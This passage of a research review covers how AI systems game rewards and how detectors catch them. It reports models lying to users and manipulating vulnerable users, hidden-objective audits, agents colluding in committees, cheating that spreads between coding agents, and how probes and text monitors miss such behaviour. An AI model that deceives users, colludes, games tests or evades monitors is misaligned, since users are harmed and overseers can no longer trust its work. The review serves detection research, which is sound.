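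If the reward is a person's rating, there may be no file to check. *REALab* (2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings rise. Both kinds of tampering are possible with human ratings. An assistant can corrupt the inputs to the rating by misleading the user about what it did, or alter the standard behind the rating by changing what the user wants.

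Williams and colleagues produced both kinds of influence by training language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for a booking, but the tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. An operator could catch this lie automatically by comparing the model's message with the tool's log.

The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Comparing the model's claims with a log would not catch a question like that, because it contains no false claim.

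In a therapy-like setting, models learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who would reward them for it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. The models scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

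*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggests that a person who did not interact with the agent could evaluate its behaviour. This is the nearest equivalent to grading again in a clean copy. An outsider would probably object if the agent encouraged drug use, but might not know what the user wanted before the conversation, and could be convinced by the same manipulative argument.

There is also no simple rule for which influences to forbid. A good adviser changes people's minds too, so a change in the user's preferences does not prove tampering the way a changed hash proves an edit. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) doubts that anyone could easily determine whether a system had influenced its users' preferences, and notes that some decisions that look harmless have large effects in aggregate.

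Experiments with people can measure some of these effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied conversations about public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and, separately, how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. Separate measurements are useful because attempts at manipulation can fail, and people can also change their minds after a harmless conversation.

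However, experiments of this kind can miss manipulation aimed at a small group. Suppose a system shifts the preferences of 2% of its users by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average shift is then only 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Recruiting only vulnerable users would require far fewer people, but the researchers would have to know which traits the system had learned to exploit.

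## Why does goal misgeneralisation escape reward-based detectors?

A reward-based detector checks for a difference between the score and what the system achieved. Goal misgeneralisation produces no such difference during training, because the reward is correct and the system earns it.

### Two goals with the same reward

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents handle unseen levels. The agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach the coin. A level ends when the agent dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always next to the right-hand wall.

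Let R be the intended reward, which the agent earns by collecting the coin, and let R′ be an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define goal misgeneralisation by comparing the agent's policy π with the best policies for these two rewards:

- On the training levels, π ≈ best policy for R′ ≈ best policy for R.
- On the new levels, π ≈ best policy for R′, which is no longer close to the best policy for R.

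Suppose an agent finishes 95 of 100 training levels. It earns 950 points and, by an independent count, collects 95 coins worth 10 points each, so the score-outcome gap is zero. The result would be the same whether the agent's goal was to get the coin or to reach the wall.

More elaborate statistics don't help, because the two agents' training records can have exactly the same distribution. Two real networks might differ in small habits, such as when they jump, but nothing in the training record links those habits to a goal.

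### Moving the coin

Once the coin is somewhere else, the two goals call for different actions, so the ordinary reward depends on which goal the agent is pursuing. The operator can therefore use the same detector, counting coins, and change only the test levels.

How often an agent collects the coin is easy to misread without a baseline. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A policy that moved right at random, with some jumps, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The researchers think the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. Its behaviour in one level supported this, as it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

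A proprietary algorithm, ACE, then examined images from 50 of the new levels without any rewards. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at one example image of each.

| Agent | Levels in which it collected the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Trained only with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
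| Pursues the average of the two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Trained further on the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

The person supplied a single bit of information, but it was a bit that the original training record did not contain.

A low reward on new levels could also mean that the agent is incompetent there. To separate the two explanations, Langosco and colleagues tested whether a run was better explained by an agent pursuing a goal or by a simple policy without one. In a small grid world, a run in which the agent headed for the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a run in which it got lost. A correct run also scored 0.9999, so the test can identify a misgeneralised goal only when combined with the reward. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

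A missed coin also doesn't show which wrong goal the agent has learned. The CoinRun agent could have learned to move right or to seek the end wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it reached it, so "move right" was the better description of its goal.

Varying the training levels can prevent misgeneralisation, but an operator can't assume that any fixed amount of variety is enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where a mouse searched for cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to make the region containing the cheese quite large before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's location.

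### Predicting what an agent will pursue

In CoinRun, the researchers knew to move the coin. With a less familiar system, an operator has to guess which changes would separate the intended goal from the learned one.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether an agent's training history can guide that guess. They trained agents to reach an object in a small maze. Each object had a colour and a shape, so an agent rewarded for reaching red crosses might learn to seek crosses, red objects or both. Some agents then had a second stage of training with another target. The researchers trained 108 agents this way and another 190 with distracting objects in the maze. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. The test objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been part of a target.

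The agents' choices in these unfamiliar mazes were consistent. A ranking of objects fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses mainly sought crosses, but one trained on red diamonds mainly sought red objects.

Earlier training targets also continued to affect what agents preferred. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. Someone who examined only the last stage of training would have had no reason to test for that preference.

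Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from the sequence of targets. It gives each object a value based on weights for its colour and shape, and simulates how each training stage changes the weights. If two objects have values a and b, the predicted probability that the agent reaches the first one is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + 1),

where the 1 represents reaching neither. For an agent trained only on red crosses, the published parameters give a blue cross a value of about 0.57 and a red ring a value of about −1.34, assuming that training runs to convergence. The agent should therefore reach the blue cross in 58% of episodes, the red ring in 9% and neither in 33%.

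Across all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs with a clear preference, or 79.0% when the researchers ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that considered only the last training stage scored 77.3% and 71.7% respectively. The researchers fitted the model's 57 parameters to these same data, but overfitting was probably slight, because the model's average error was almost the same on training histories left out of the fit.

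The model is far from a general warning system. It covers one type of neural network, simple mazes and at most two training stages, and the researchers knew in advance that colour and shape were the features that could matter. Listing the relevant features for a language model would be much harder. Even an accurate forecast only helps the operator choose which situations to test, and the operator still has to observe what a particular agent does in them.

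### Searching for situations where the goals diverge

An operator can also have a program search during training for situations that reveal a misgeneralised goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) bases this search on regret, the best return any policy could earn in a level minus the return the agent's policy earns there. A mouse that always runs to the top left corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is somewhere else it could have reached.

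Ordinary training maximises the average return, which can hide rare failures. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce this mouse, even though it would fail if the cheese were usually elsewhere in deployment.

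Minimax regret training instead minimises the highest regret that an adversary can find by choosing the levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary selects levels where doing so lowers the mouse's return, and the mouse trains on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible is also within 0.01 of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. This version of the theorem assumes that the policy can observe the whole level.

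They compared ordinary random sampling with regret-based methods in three grid worlds. With random sampling, agents in two of the environments learned the wrong goal unless roughly 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods succeeded with fewer such levels in most cases. The strongest one, which calculated the best possible return exactly, was robust in every environment even when only 0.001% of the underlying levels distinguished the goals.

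That exact calculation is rarely available. A practical method estimates the best possible return in a level as the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. In one of the grid worlds, the agent had to collect keys and open chests, and the levels that distinguished the goals had few chests. The agent seldom earned a high return in those levels by chance, so the estimate was too low and the levels appeared to have little regret. As a result, one regret-based method did worse than random sampling.

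Regret is calculated from reward, so the search is still a reward-based detector applied to better-chosen levels. It depends on the reward being correct in unusual situations, where designers are most likely to have made mistakes. It also needs a simulator that can create levels that separate the goals. When the training levels included none, the search worked only if it could make them by editing existing levels.

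### Could an operator just ask?

If nobody can construct a situation that reveals the misgeneralised goal, an operator might train the system to answer questions honestly and then ask what it knows. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this training can also misgeneralise.

One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer correctly labels every training example. The developers want the model to report its own best judgement, but it could instead learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies give identical answers on the training examples. They differ when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second policy would call that code correct even if the model could detect the flaw.

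The proof generalises this example in three steps:

1. If two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, the training feedback cannot favour one over the other.
2. If a training method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it might produce one that pursues the unintended objective elsewhere.
3. An evaluator who is always right in training but wrong in some other situation creates such a pair of objectives, since honest answers and answers that match the evaluator's judgement coincide until that situation arises.

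A separate theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If those mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every fully capable agent will reproduce the evaluator's judgements, including the mistakes. This result holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only its reward.

The impossibility theorem shows only that a dishonest agent is possible, not how likely one is. It also assumes that the training method has no bias towards any of the agents that perform equally well in training, but real methods do. For example, Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape over colour, and the CoinRun agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. A consistent bias towards some goals helps only if it favours the intended one, which it did not in CoinRun.

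Friedl and colleagues consider questions about facts in the world, not about a system's own goals. Questions about goals seem no easier, because developers cannot check the answers using behaviour that fits several goals. Friedl and colleagues also assume in their model that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. If they don't, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

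The theorem leaves two main ways forward. Developers can extend training to situations where honest answers differ from the evaluator's judgements, as long as someone can determine the truth in those situations. They can also use evidence other than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from tools that examine a model's internal workings.

### Reading the policy

Inspecting the system requires a different detector because it uses evidence that the agent's behaviour and rewards may not contain. Inspection is easiest when the policy is a decision tree, a series of if-then tests that ends in an action.

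*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trained a tree to cross a small grid world while avoiding lava. The goal was always in the top right corner, and the agent solved the task consistently. But the tree only had rules for avoiding lava and for keeping an empty space on the agent's left, which made it follow the wall. It had no rule for finding the goal. The researchers could see this before testing the agent anywhere else. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did neural-network policies. A new tree trained with random positions contained rules for finding the goal.

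By Langosco and colleagues' definition, this might be a failure of ability rather than goal misgeneralisation, since an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing any goal. It is still useful evidence, because reading the rules revealed a fault that did not show up in the reward on the training level.

The method works only if the tree is the policy itself. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree that imitates it, but in the same paper's experiments such trees often performed much worse than the networks they copied. An inaccurate copy could mislead an inspector. Training the tree directly avoids that problem but can reduce performance. On a simulated moon landing, the directly trained tree averaged −57 points, compared with 241 for an ordinary network. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, notes that trees also struggle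 with images and text, so they are not a practical substitute for a language model.

Neural networks are harder to read, and different parts of one agent can suggest different goals. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin's visibility made no discernible difference. In the test with the permeable wall, the critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, but the actor kept moving the agent through it. Someone who inspected only the critic would correctly conclude that the agent wasn't seeking the coin, but would wrongly predict that it stopped at the wall.

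### Auditing a language model for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether people could discover a language model's hidden objective. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of those errors and trained it not to reveal its objective.

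The researchers deliberately used a faulty reward, so this was not goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, but they faced a similar ambiguity. The model might have learned 47 separate habits, or it might have learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models liked, and both would earn the same reward in training. The researchers used the five errors they had held back to distinguish the two. The model began to exploit those errors too, along with new ones it read about in a prompt, which is strong evidence for the general objective.

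Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and failed. The successful teams located the small set of documents about reward-model errors. Some used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to find features that were highly active on those documents.

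*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) emphasises that this success relied heavily on the training data. Marks and colleagues found that a simpler text search could have replaced the sparse autoencoder in the fastest team's solution. They also acknowledge that the audit may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because a few documents stated the key facts outright. The CoinRun levels contain no such document. An auditor who examined every level could learn that the coin was always at the end, which would reveal the ambiguity but not which goal the agent had learned.

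An audit of a single model by four teams cannot establish how often these methods work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit up to ten guesses per investigation. It found the behaviour about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and just over 50% of the time with the best tools. These tools had another model write a wide variety of prompts, so they were also better at finding situations that reveal the behaviour.

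One hidden behaviour was to give researchers from Anthropic only enthusiastic feedback while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation usually didn't reveal it. The investigator found it after a tool had the model write messages that its users might send, some of which mentioned working at Anthropic. When the investigator sent those messages back, the model responded with lavish praise.

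One tool that examined the models' internal activity raised the success rate from 0% to 88% on a model that subtly opposed AI regulation, but such tools helped mainly with models that were already easier to audit. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue, but the investigator ignored it or followed a false lead. All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would accuse an ordinary model of having a hidden objective.

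## Can group exploitation be seen by watching each agent alone?

Suppose two agents each set a high or a low price in every round, and each chooses the high price half the time. Honest agents choose independently, while colluding agents always match. In both cases, each agent's own record is a random sequence of highs and lows with the same distribution. A detector that judges each agent from its own record can therefore do no better than chance, however many rounds the record covers.

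A detector with access to both records can count matches. Honest agents match in all ten rounds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Flagging pairs that match in all ten rounds therefore gives 100% recall and a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

Less consistent colluders are harder to catch. If they match only 75% of the time, flagging pairs with eight or more matches in ten rounds catches 53% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5.5% of honest ones. Over 100 rounds, flagging pairs with 62 or more matches catches more than 99% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags about 1% of honest ones.

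Matching can also have an innocent cause. If honest agents respond to the same costs and match 90% of the time, about 35% of honest pairs will match ten times in a row. The detector then needs data on those costs so it can look for matches the costs don't explain. Large systems produce more coincidences. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, so even if all of them are honest and independent, on average about one pair will match ten times by chance.

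### Looking inside each agent

Colluding agents may behave normally but still differ internally from honest ones. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers had already used probes to detect deception by single agents, and Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test probes on groups. In its main task, a committee of four agents discusses a decision, such as which of two patients should receive a liver, and then votes. In half the runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to push for the worse option and a private channel for planning.

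The probe gives each agent a score, and the researchers compared five ways of combining the agents' scores or activations into one group score. Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0. Peak Suspicion is the highest score, 2.1. Deception Split is the average of the top two scores minus the average of the bottom two, or 1.9. If an unfamiliar task raised every agent's score by 2, Peak Suspicion would rise to 4.1 and might cause a false alarm, but Deception Split would stay at 1.9.

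Rose and colleagues trained the methods on committee discussions, then tested them on other tasks without retraining. These tasks include code review, stock analysis, news writing and a card game in which two colluding players pass hidden signals. The table gives the AUROC for three of these tests.

| Method | How it combines the agents | New tasks, Qwen3-32B | Card game, GPT-OSS-20B | Uninstructed collusion, Qwen3-32B |
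|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | Highest score | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Deception Split | Top two scores minus bottom two | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | Classifier using the mean and spread of the scores | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Sorted Concatenation | Classifier using every agent's activations, in order of score | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | Average similarity between the agents' activations | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

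For each of the four models that Rose and colleagues studied, at least one method scored 0.99 or better on the card game, though not always the same one. Activation Alignment was the best method for GPT-OSS-20B on the card game but did no better than guessing for Qwen3-32B on the new tasks. The best method depends on how many agents collude and how much collusion changes each agent, and an operator doesn't know either in advance.

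A detector can also have a high AUROC but poor recall at a strict threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model with the best results overall, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 on the new tasks but caught only 38% of the collusion at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Collusion or just the instruction?

Every colluder in NARCBench was instructed to collude, and no honest agent was. Rose and colleagues also discarded committee runs in which the instructed agents failed to collude. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the instruction, whether or not an agent acted on it. As a check, the researchers trained a probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it failed, as expected. But neither group had the instruction, so this check could not show whether a collusion probe was recognising only the instruction.

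Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused it. The refusers' prompts included an extra sentence saying they had decided not to go along. A probe built with the NARCBench recipe had an AUROC of 0.46 for telling colluders from refusers, which is no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, which looks for agents whose activations differ from normal ones. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

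The researchers then trained a new probe with refusers among its examples of innocent behaviour, and its AUROC on the same comparison was 1.00. But the probe could have reached that score by detecting the extra sentence in the refusers' prompts. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Some of that fall may have occurred because the new inputs were unlike the probe's training data. However, with the instruction in place, the probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which agents received the instruction but never acted on it.

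Mohsin and Rahman also warn against evaluating these detectors on runs scored after the vote, when the outcome reveals the answer. A rule that flagged any run with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but could detect nothing before it. The AUROC of language-model judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote. Evaluations can avoid this problem by scoring every attempt, including failed ones, before the outcome is known.

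The last pitfall is comparing probes with text monitors without checking how much evidence the text contains. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's preferred option in public before the vote. The new probe caught 86% of all attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, while a classifier that knew every agent's public position in every round caught 5%. A language-model judge that read the discussions caught 25%, perhaps by using cues such as tone. The 5% that Mohsin and Rahman treat as a ceiling for text monitors therefore can't be a strict one. The comparison still suggests that much of the probe's advantage came from evidence that the public discussion lacked.

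### Can a probe detect the decision?

Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them the choice was theirs, to separate the decision from the instruction. Some agents joined in and others refused. A probe trained to tell these two groups apart cannot rely on the instruction, because both groups received it.

| Test | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
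|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| AUROC, colluding goal trained into the weights | 0.995 | 0.93 |
| Recall before the vote at a 1% false-positive rate | 86% | 45% |

The free-choice probe kept more of its accuracy without the instruction, so the activations contain some information about the decision. But the probe is still a weak monitor, because if 1% of discussions involved collusion, only about three in ten of its flags would be correct. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private, and training it on more examples did not help.

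The test with goals in the weights used no instruction to collude. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies from colluding agents, without the instruction that had produced them, and another copy on replies from honest coordinators. In ten new scenarios with the same honest prompts for both, the first copy voted for the wrong option 96% of the time in a pilot, and the second never did. The probe trained on instructed colluders separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, so it can respond to more than the text of an instruction.

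The probe behind that result may have detected a trace of the colluders' writing style left by the fine-tuning, not the goal itself. Its old threshold also no longer worked, flagging every run with the implanted goal but also 21% of runs with the honest copy and 28% with the original model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms at its threshold but caught only 14% of the runs with the implanted goal.

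### Searching for a group of unknown size

Deception Split assumes that exactly two of four agents collude. A scan statistic drops this assumption by searching for the group that stands out most. Statisticians first used such methods to look for unusual regions on a map. Mohsin and Rahman's version takes n agents and, for each possible group C of c agents, calculates

S(C) = (average score inside C − average score outside C) / √(1/c + 1/(n − c)).

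The denominator is larger when either side has few agents, because small groups are more likely to have an extreme average by chance. The detector uses the largest value of S as its suspicion score and reports the group with that value.

Suppose five agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1.

| Suspected group | Average inside | Average outside | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring agent | 3.00 | 0.75 | 2.01 |
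| Top two | 2.80 | 0.13 | 2.92 |
| Top three | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.19 |
| Top four | 1.53 | −0.10 | 1.45 |

The scan selects the top two agents. For any given size, the highest-scoring agents always form the best group, so the scan needs to check only one group of each size. With 20 agents, it checks 19 groups instead of about a million.

With the probe trained on instructed colluders, the scan identified almost exactly the right agents before the vote. But that probe responds mainly to the instruction, so on this benchmark the scan was largely finding the agents that had been told to collude. The scan caught 76% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, fewer than the 86% caught by taking the highest score, so its main benefit is identifying which agents are suspect.

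A scan of individual scores would not catch the two agents that always match prices. If each agent's score were its share of high prices, the colluders' scores would always be equal, so they would look less suspicious than an honest pair. The detector would need a score for each pair, such as how often the two agents match.

### Collusion that nobody instructs

Probes trained on instructed collusion are poor at detecting collusion that arises without instructions. The last column of the NARCBench table comes from an environment in which two agents check each other's work over ten rounds. A software bug stops them from sending enough text for a proper check, and sometimes they approve the work anyway. Rose and colleagues counted these approvals as collusion, which occurred in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of their five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73.

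These labels are uncertain, because an agent that approves work it can't check may just have poor judgement. A language-model judge found that agents mentioned coordination in their explanations in only 2 of the 229 rounds. On episodes released by the researchers who created the environment, Mohsin and Rahman's probe also did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because those agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. Agents can say things to each other that they leave out of their explanations, so an operator who has only the explanations could miss collusion that is obvious in the messages.

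Rose and colleagues also imitated part of the Hugging Face incident by giving agents a shared message board that contained a request for help. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution. The methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four examples are too few to rank the methods.

### Shortcuts that spread

Exploitation can also spread without a secret agreement. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents worked on tasks from ImpossibleBench, where no honest program can pass every test, and their instructions forbade special-casing. 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

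The 94% cheating rate mentioned earlier comes from an experiment in which teams of 4 or 16 agents shared a record of past submissions, labelled "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests. The rate was 4% among agents that saw only honest work in the record. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because Vaid did not assign the records at random. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would put more cheats in the record and also make the agents reading it more likely to cheat.

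Vaid also ran experiments with planted records, which avoid this problem. When Vaid added one accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in the team experiment, cheated 96% of the time instead of 44%. GPT-4.1's rate rose to 86%, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose to 58%, up from 17%. The effect was large in these three models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

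A detector that examines each submission separately can catch these cheats, because each one is visible in the agent's own code. Vaid identified them this way, using a program to flag suspicious code and language models to confirm the flags. Watching agents one at a time fails at an earlier stage, when developers test a model alone to predict how it will behave in a team.

Catching a cheat doesn't stop it from spreading if other agents can still see it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record. Of the 172 agents that then read the record, 59 cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

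Cheating also passed between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six others. Agents cheated 44% of the time when they had a cheating neighbour and 2% of the time when they didn't. The overall rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. The spread was not inevitable, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

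### A smaller effect in another experiment

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found much weaker peer influence. They put 1,260 agents from seven models in teams of three and added a scripted fourth teammate to each team. Every agent had an impossible programming task. The scripted teammate announced that it had cheated, announced that it had reported the faulty test and left it failing, or stayed silent.

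Agents cheated in 66.2% of cases with a cheating teammate, 62.9% with a silent one and 55.7% with an honest one. Compared with a silent teammate, an honest one lowered the rate more than a cheating one raised it.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Vaid's agents saw working code for the problem they were solving, while Ozer and colleagues gave each agent a different task and only a short message about what the teammate had done. Ozer and colleagues also put their agents under more pressure by telling them that three earlier attempts had failed and drawn criticism, which left less room for a bad example to increase cheating. Some models always cheated and others never did, regardless of the message. The high rates in Vaid's experiments may therefore depend on agents seeing a usable solution as well as a sign that others accept it.

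### When does copying take off?

Whether a copied hack dies out or takes over depends on the task as well as the agents. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied chains in which each agent sees k programs that passed the tests and then writes its own. Let θ be the chance that an agent adopts a hack after seeing exactly one hacked program, and let u be its success rate when it sees none. While hacks are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing programs by about

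R = kθ / u.

The share of hacks grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five programs and has a 10% chance of adopting a hack. On easy tasks, where it succeeds honestly 80% of the time, R is about 0.63, so a 2% share falls to about 1.3% at the next step. On hard tasks, with a 25% success rate, R is 2 and the share doubles to 4%. The agents are equally likely to adopt a hack in both cases, but hard tasks leave fewer honest programs to dilute the hacks.

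In the experiments, the hacks came from small models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After seeing ten programs from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. GPT-5.5's rate was low partly because the test covered only its first attempt. When that attempt failed and it could retry with the error messages, it hacked in 25% of cases. In some chains, the hack also became more common after the original cheater had left, as later agents added more persuasive comments to justify it.

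A hack can also change form as it passes between agents. Hu and colleagues had the cheating models write plans in ordinary language for other agents to turn into code. When one of the cheating models wrote the plans, every coding model tested produced some hacks, while plans from a normal model led to almost no hacks. A detector that examined only the code would flag the coding agent, but replacing that agent would leave the planner that caused the hack in place. To trace the hack to the planner, the operator needs a record of what each agent read before it acted.

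Separate verifiers blocked most of the hacks, but even the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers missed more hacks when Hu and colleagues told them the code had passed its tests. An operator who wants an independent judgement should withhold the test result from the verifier, because that is the score the hack inflates.

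## What did a separate detector for each kind achieve?

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) made the most direct attempt to give each kind of reward hacking its own detector. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, they divided hacks into six categories and wrote an algorithm for each.

Two of the paper's categories are specification gaming and proxy gaming, which it calls "proxy optimisation". It splits reward tampering into two categories, one of which is "wireheading", where an agent modifies how it processes or perceives its own reward. "Exploitation patterns" are abuses of bugs in the environment. "Objective misalignment" is behaviour that departs from what the designers intended, such as a navigation agent taking inefficient paths. No category covers exploitation by groups of agents.

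### How the six detectors work

The specification gaming detector divides the proxy reward by the true reward. It learns the usual ratio from normal episodes (single runs of a task) and flags any episode whose ratio is too far from it. If an agent normally earns 2 proxy points for each point of true reward and now earns 10, something is probably wrong. The detector measures the difference as a KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.3. However, KL divergence compares probability distributions, and the published formula applies it to a median, which is a single number. Another team therefore could not rebuild the detector from the formula alone.

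The proxy optimisation detector also needs the true reward. It calculates the correlation between proxy and true reward over 50 time steps and flags a fall of more than 0.5 from the level expected from early training. Adding the same amount to every proxy reward doesn't change the correlation. If the true rewards are 1, 2 and 3 and the proxy rewards are 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is 1, although the ratio of proxy to true reward is unusually high, at between about 4 and 11.

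The reward tampering detector uses only the rewards. It summarises each episode in ten statistics, such as the mean, the trend and the number of sudden jumps, and gives them to an isolation forest. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and treats an episode as anomalous if only a few splits separate it from the rest. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores in the training data, so the detector flags about 10% of episodes that resemble that data. It can catch a sudden spike, but an agent that inflated its rewards smoothly might look normal.

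For objective misalignment, the detector looks at actions. From normal episodes, it estimates the probability of each action given the previous two, then calculates the perplexity of a new episode:

perplexity = 2^(−average of log₂ P).

An episode's perplexity would be 4 if every action had a probability of 1/4, and would rise to 16 if every action had a probability of 1/16. The detector flags episodes whose perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the mean. It therefore finds unusual behaviour, which may not be bad. The detector would probably not flag the CoinRun agent, because the agent ran and jumped much as it had in training.

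The exploitation detector flags extreme scores. If the middle half of normal scores lies between 40 and 60, a range of 20, the detector flags any score more than 60 points (three times the range) above 60 or below 40, which means above 120 or below −20. It would miss a bug that raised the score to 110.

The wireheading detector looks for changes to the reward process using checksums, which work like the hashes in Atinafu and Cohen's integrity check. It also traces system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) to find unauthorised access to the reward code.

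A weighted vote combines the six results, giving more weight to detectors that are confident and have been accurate in the past.

### Results by category

Shihab and colleagues tested the detectors on five Atari games, four simulated robots, three grid worlds and three environments built to provoke hacking. They trained agents with five reinforcement-learning algorithms and collected 15,247 episodes. Three experts labelled 2,156 of these and judged 21.3% to contain hacking. The table gives the results on the labelled episodes. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct.

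| Category | Evidence | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Proxy and true reward | 82.3% | 87.1% | 0.85 |
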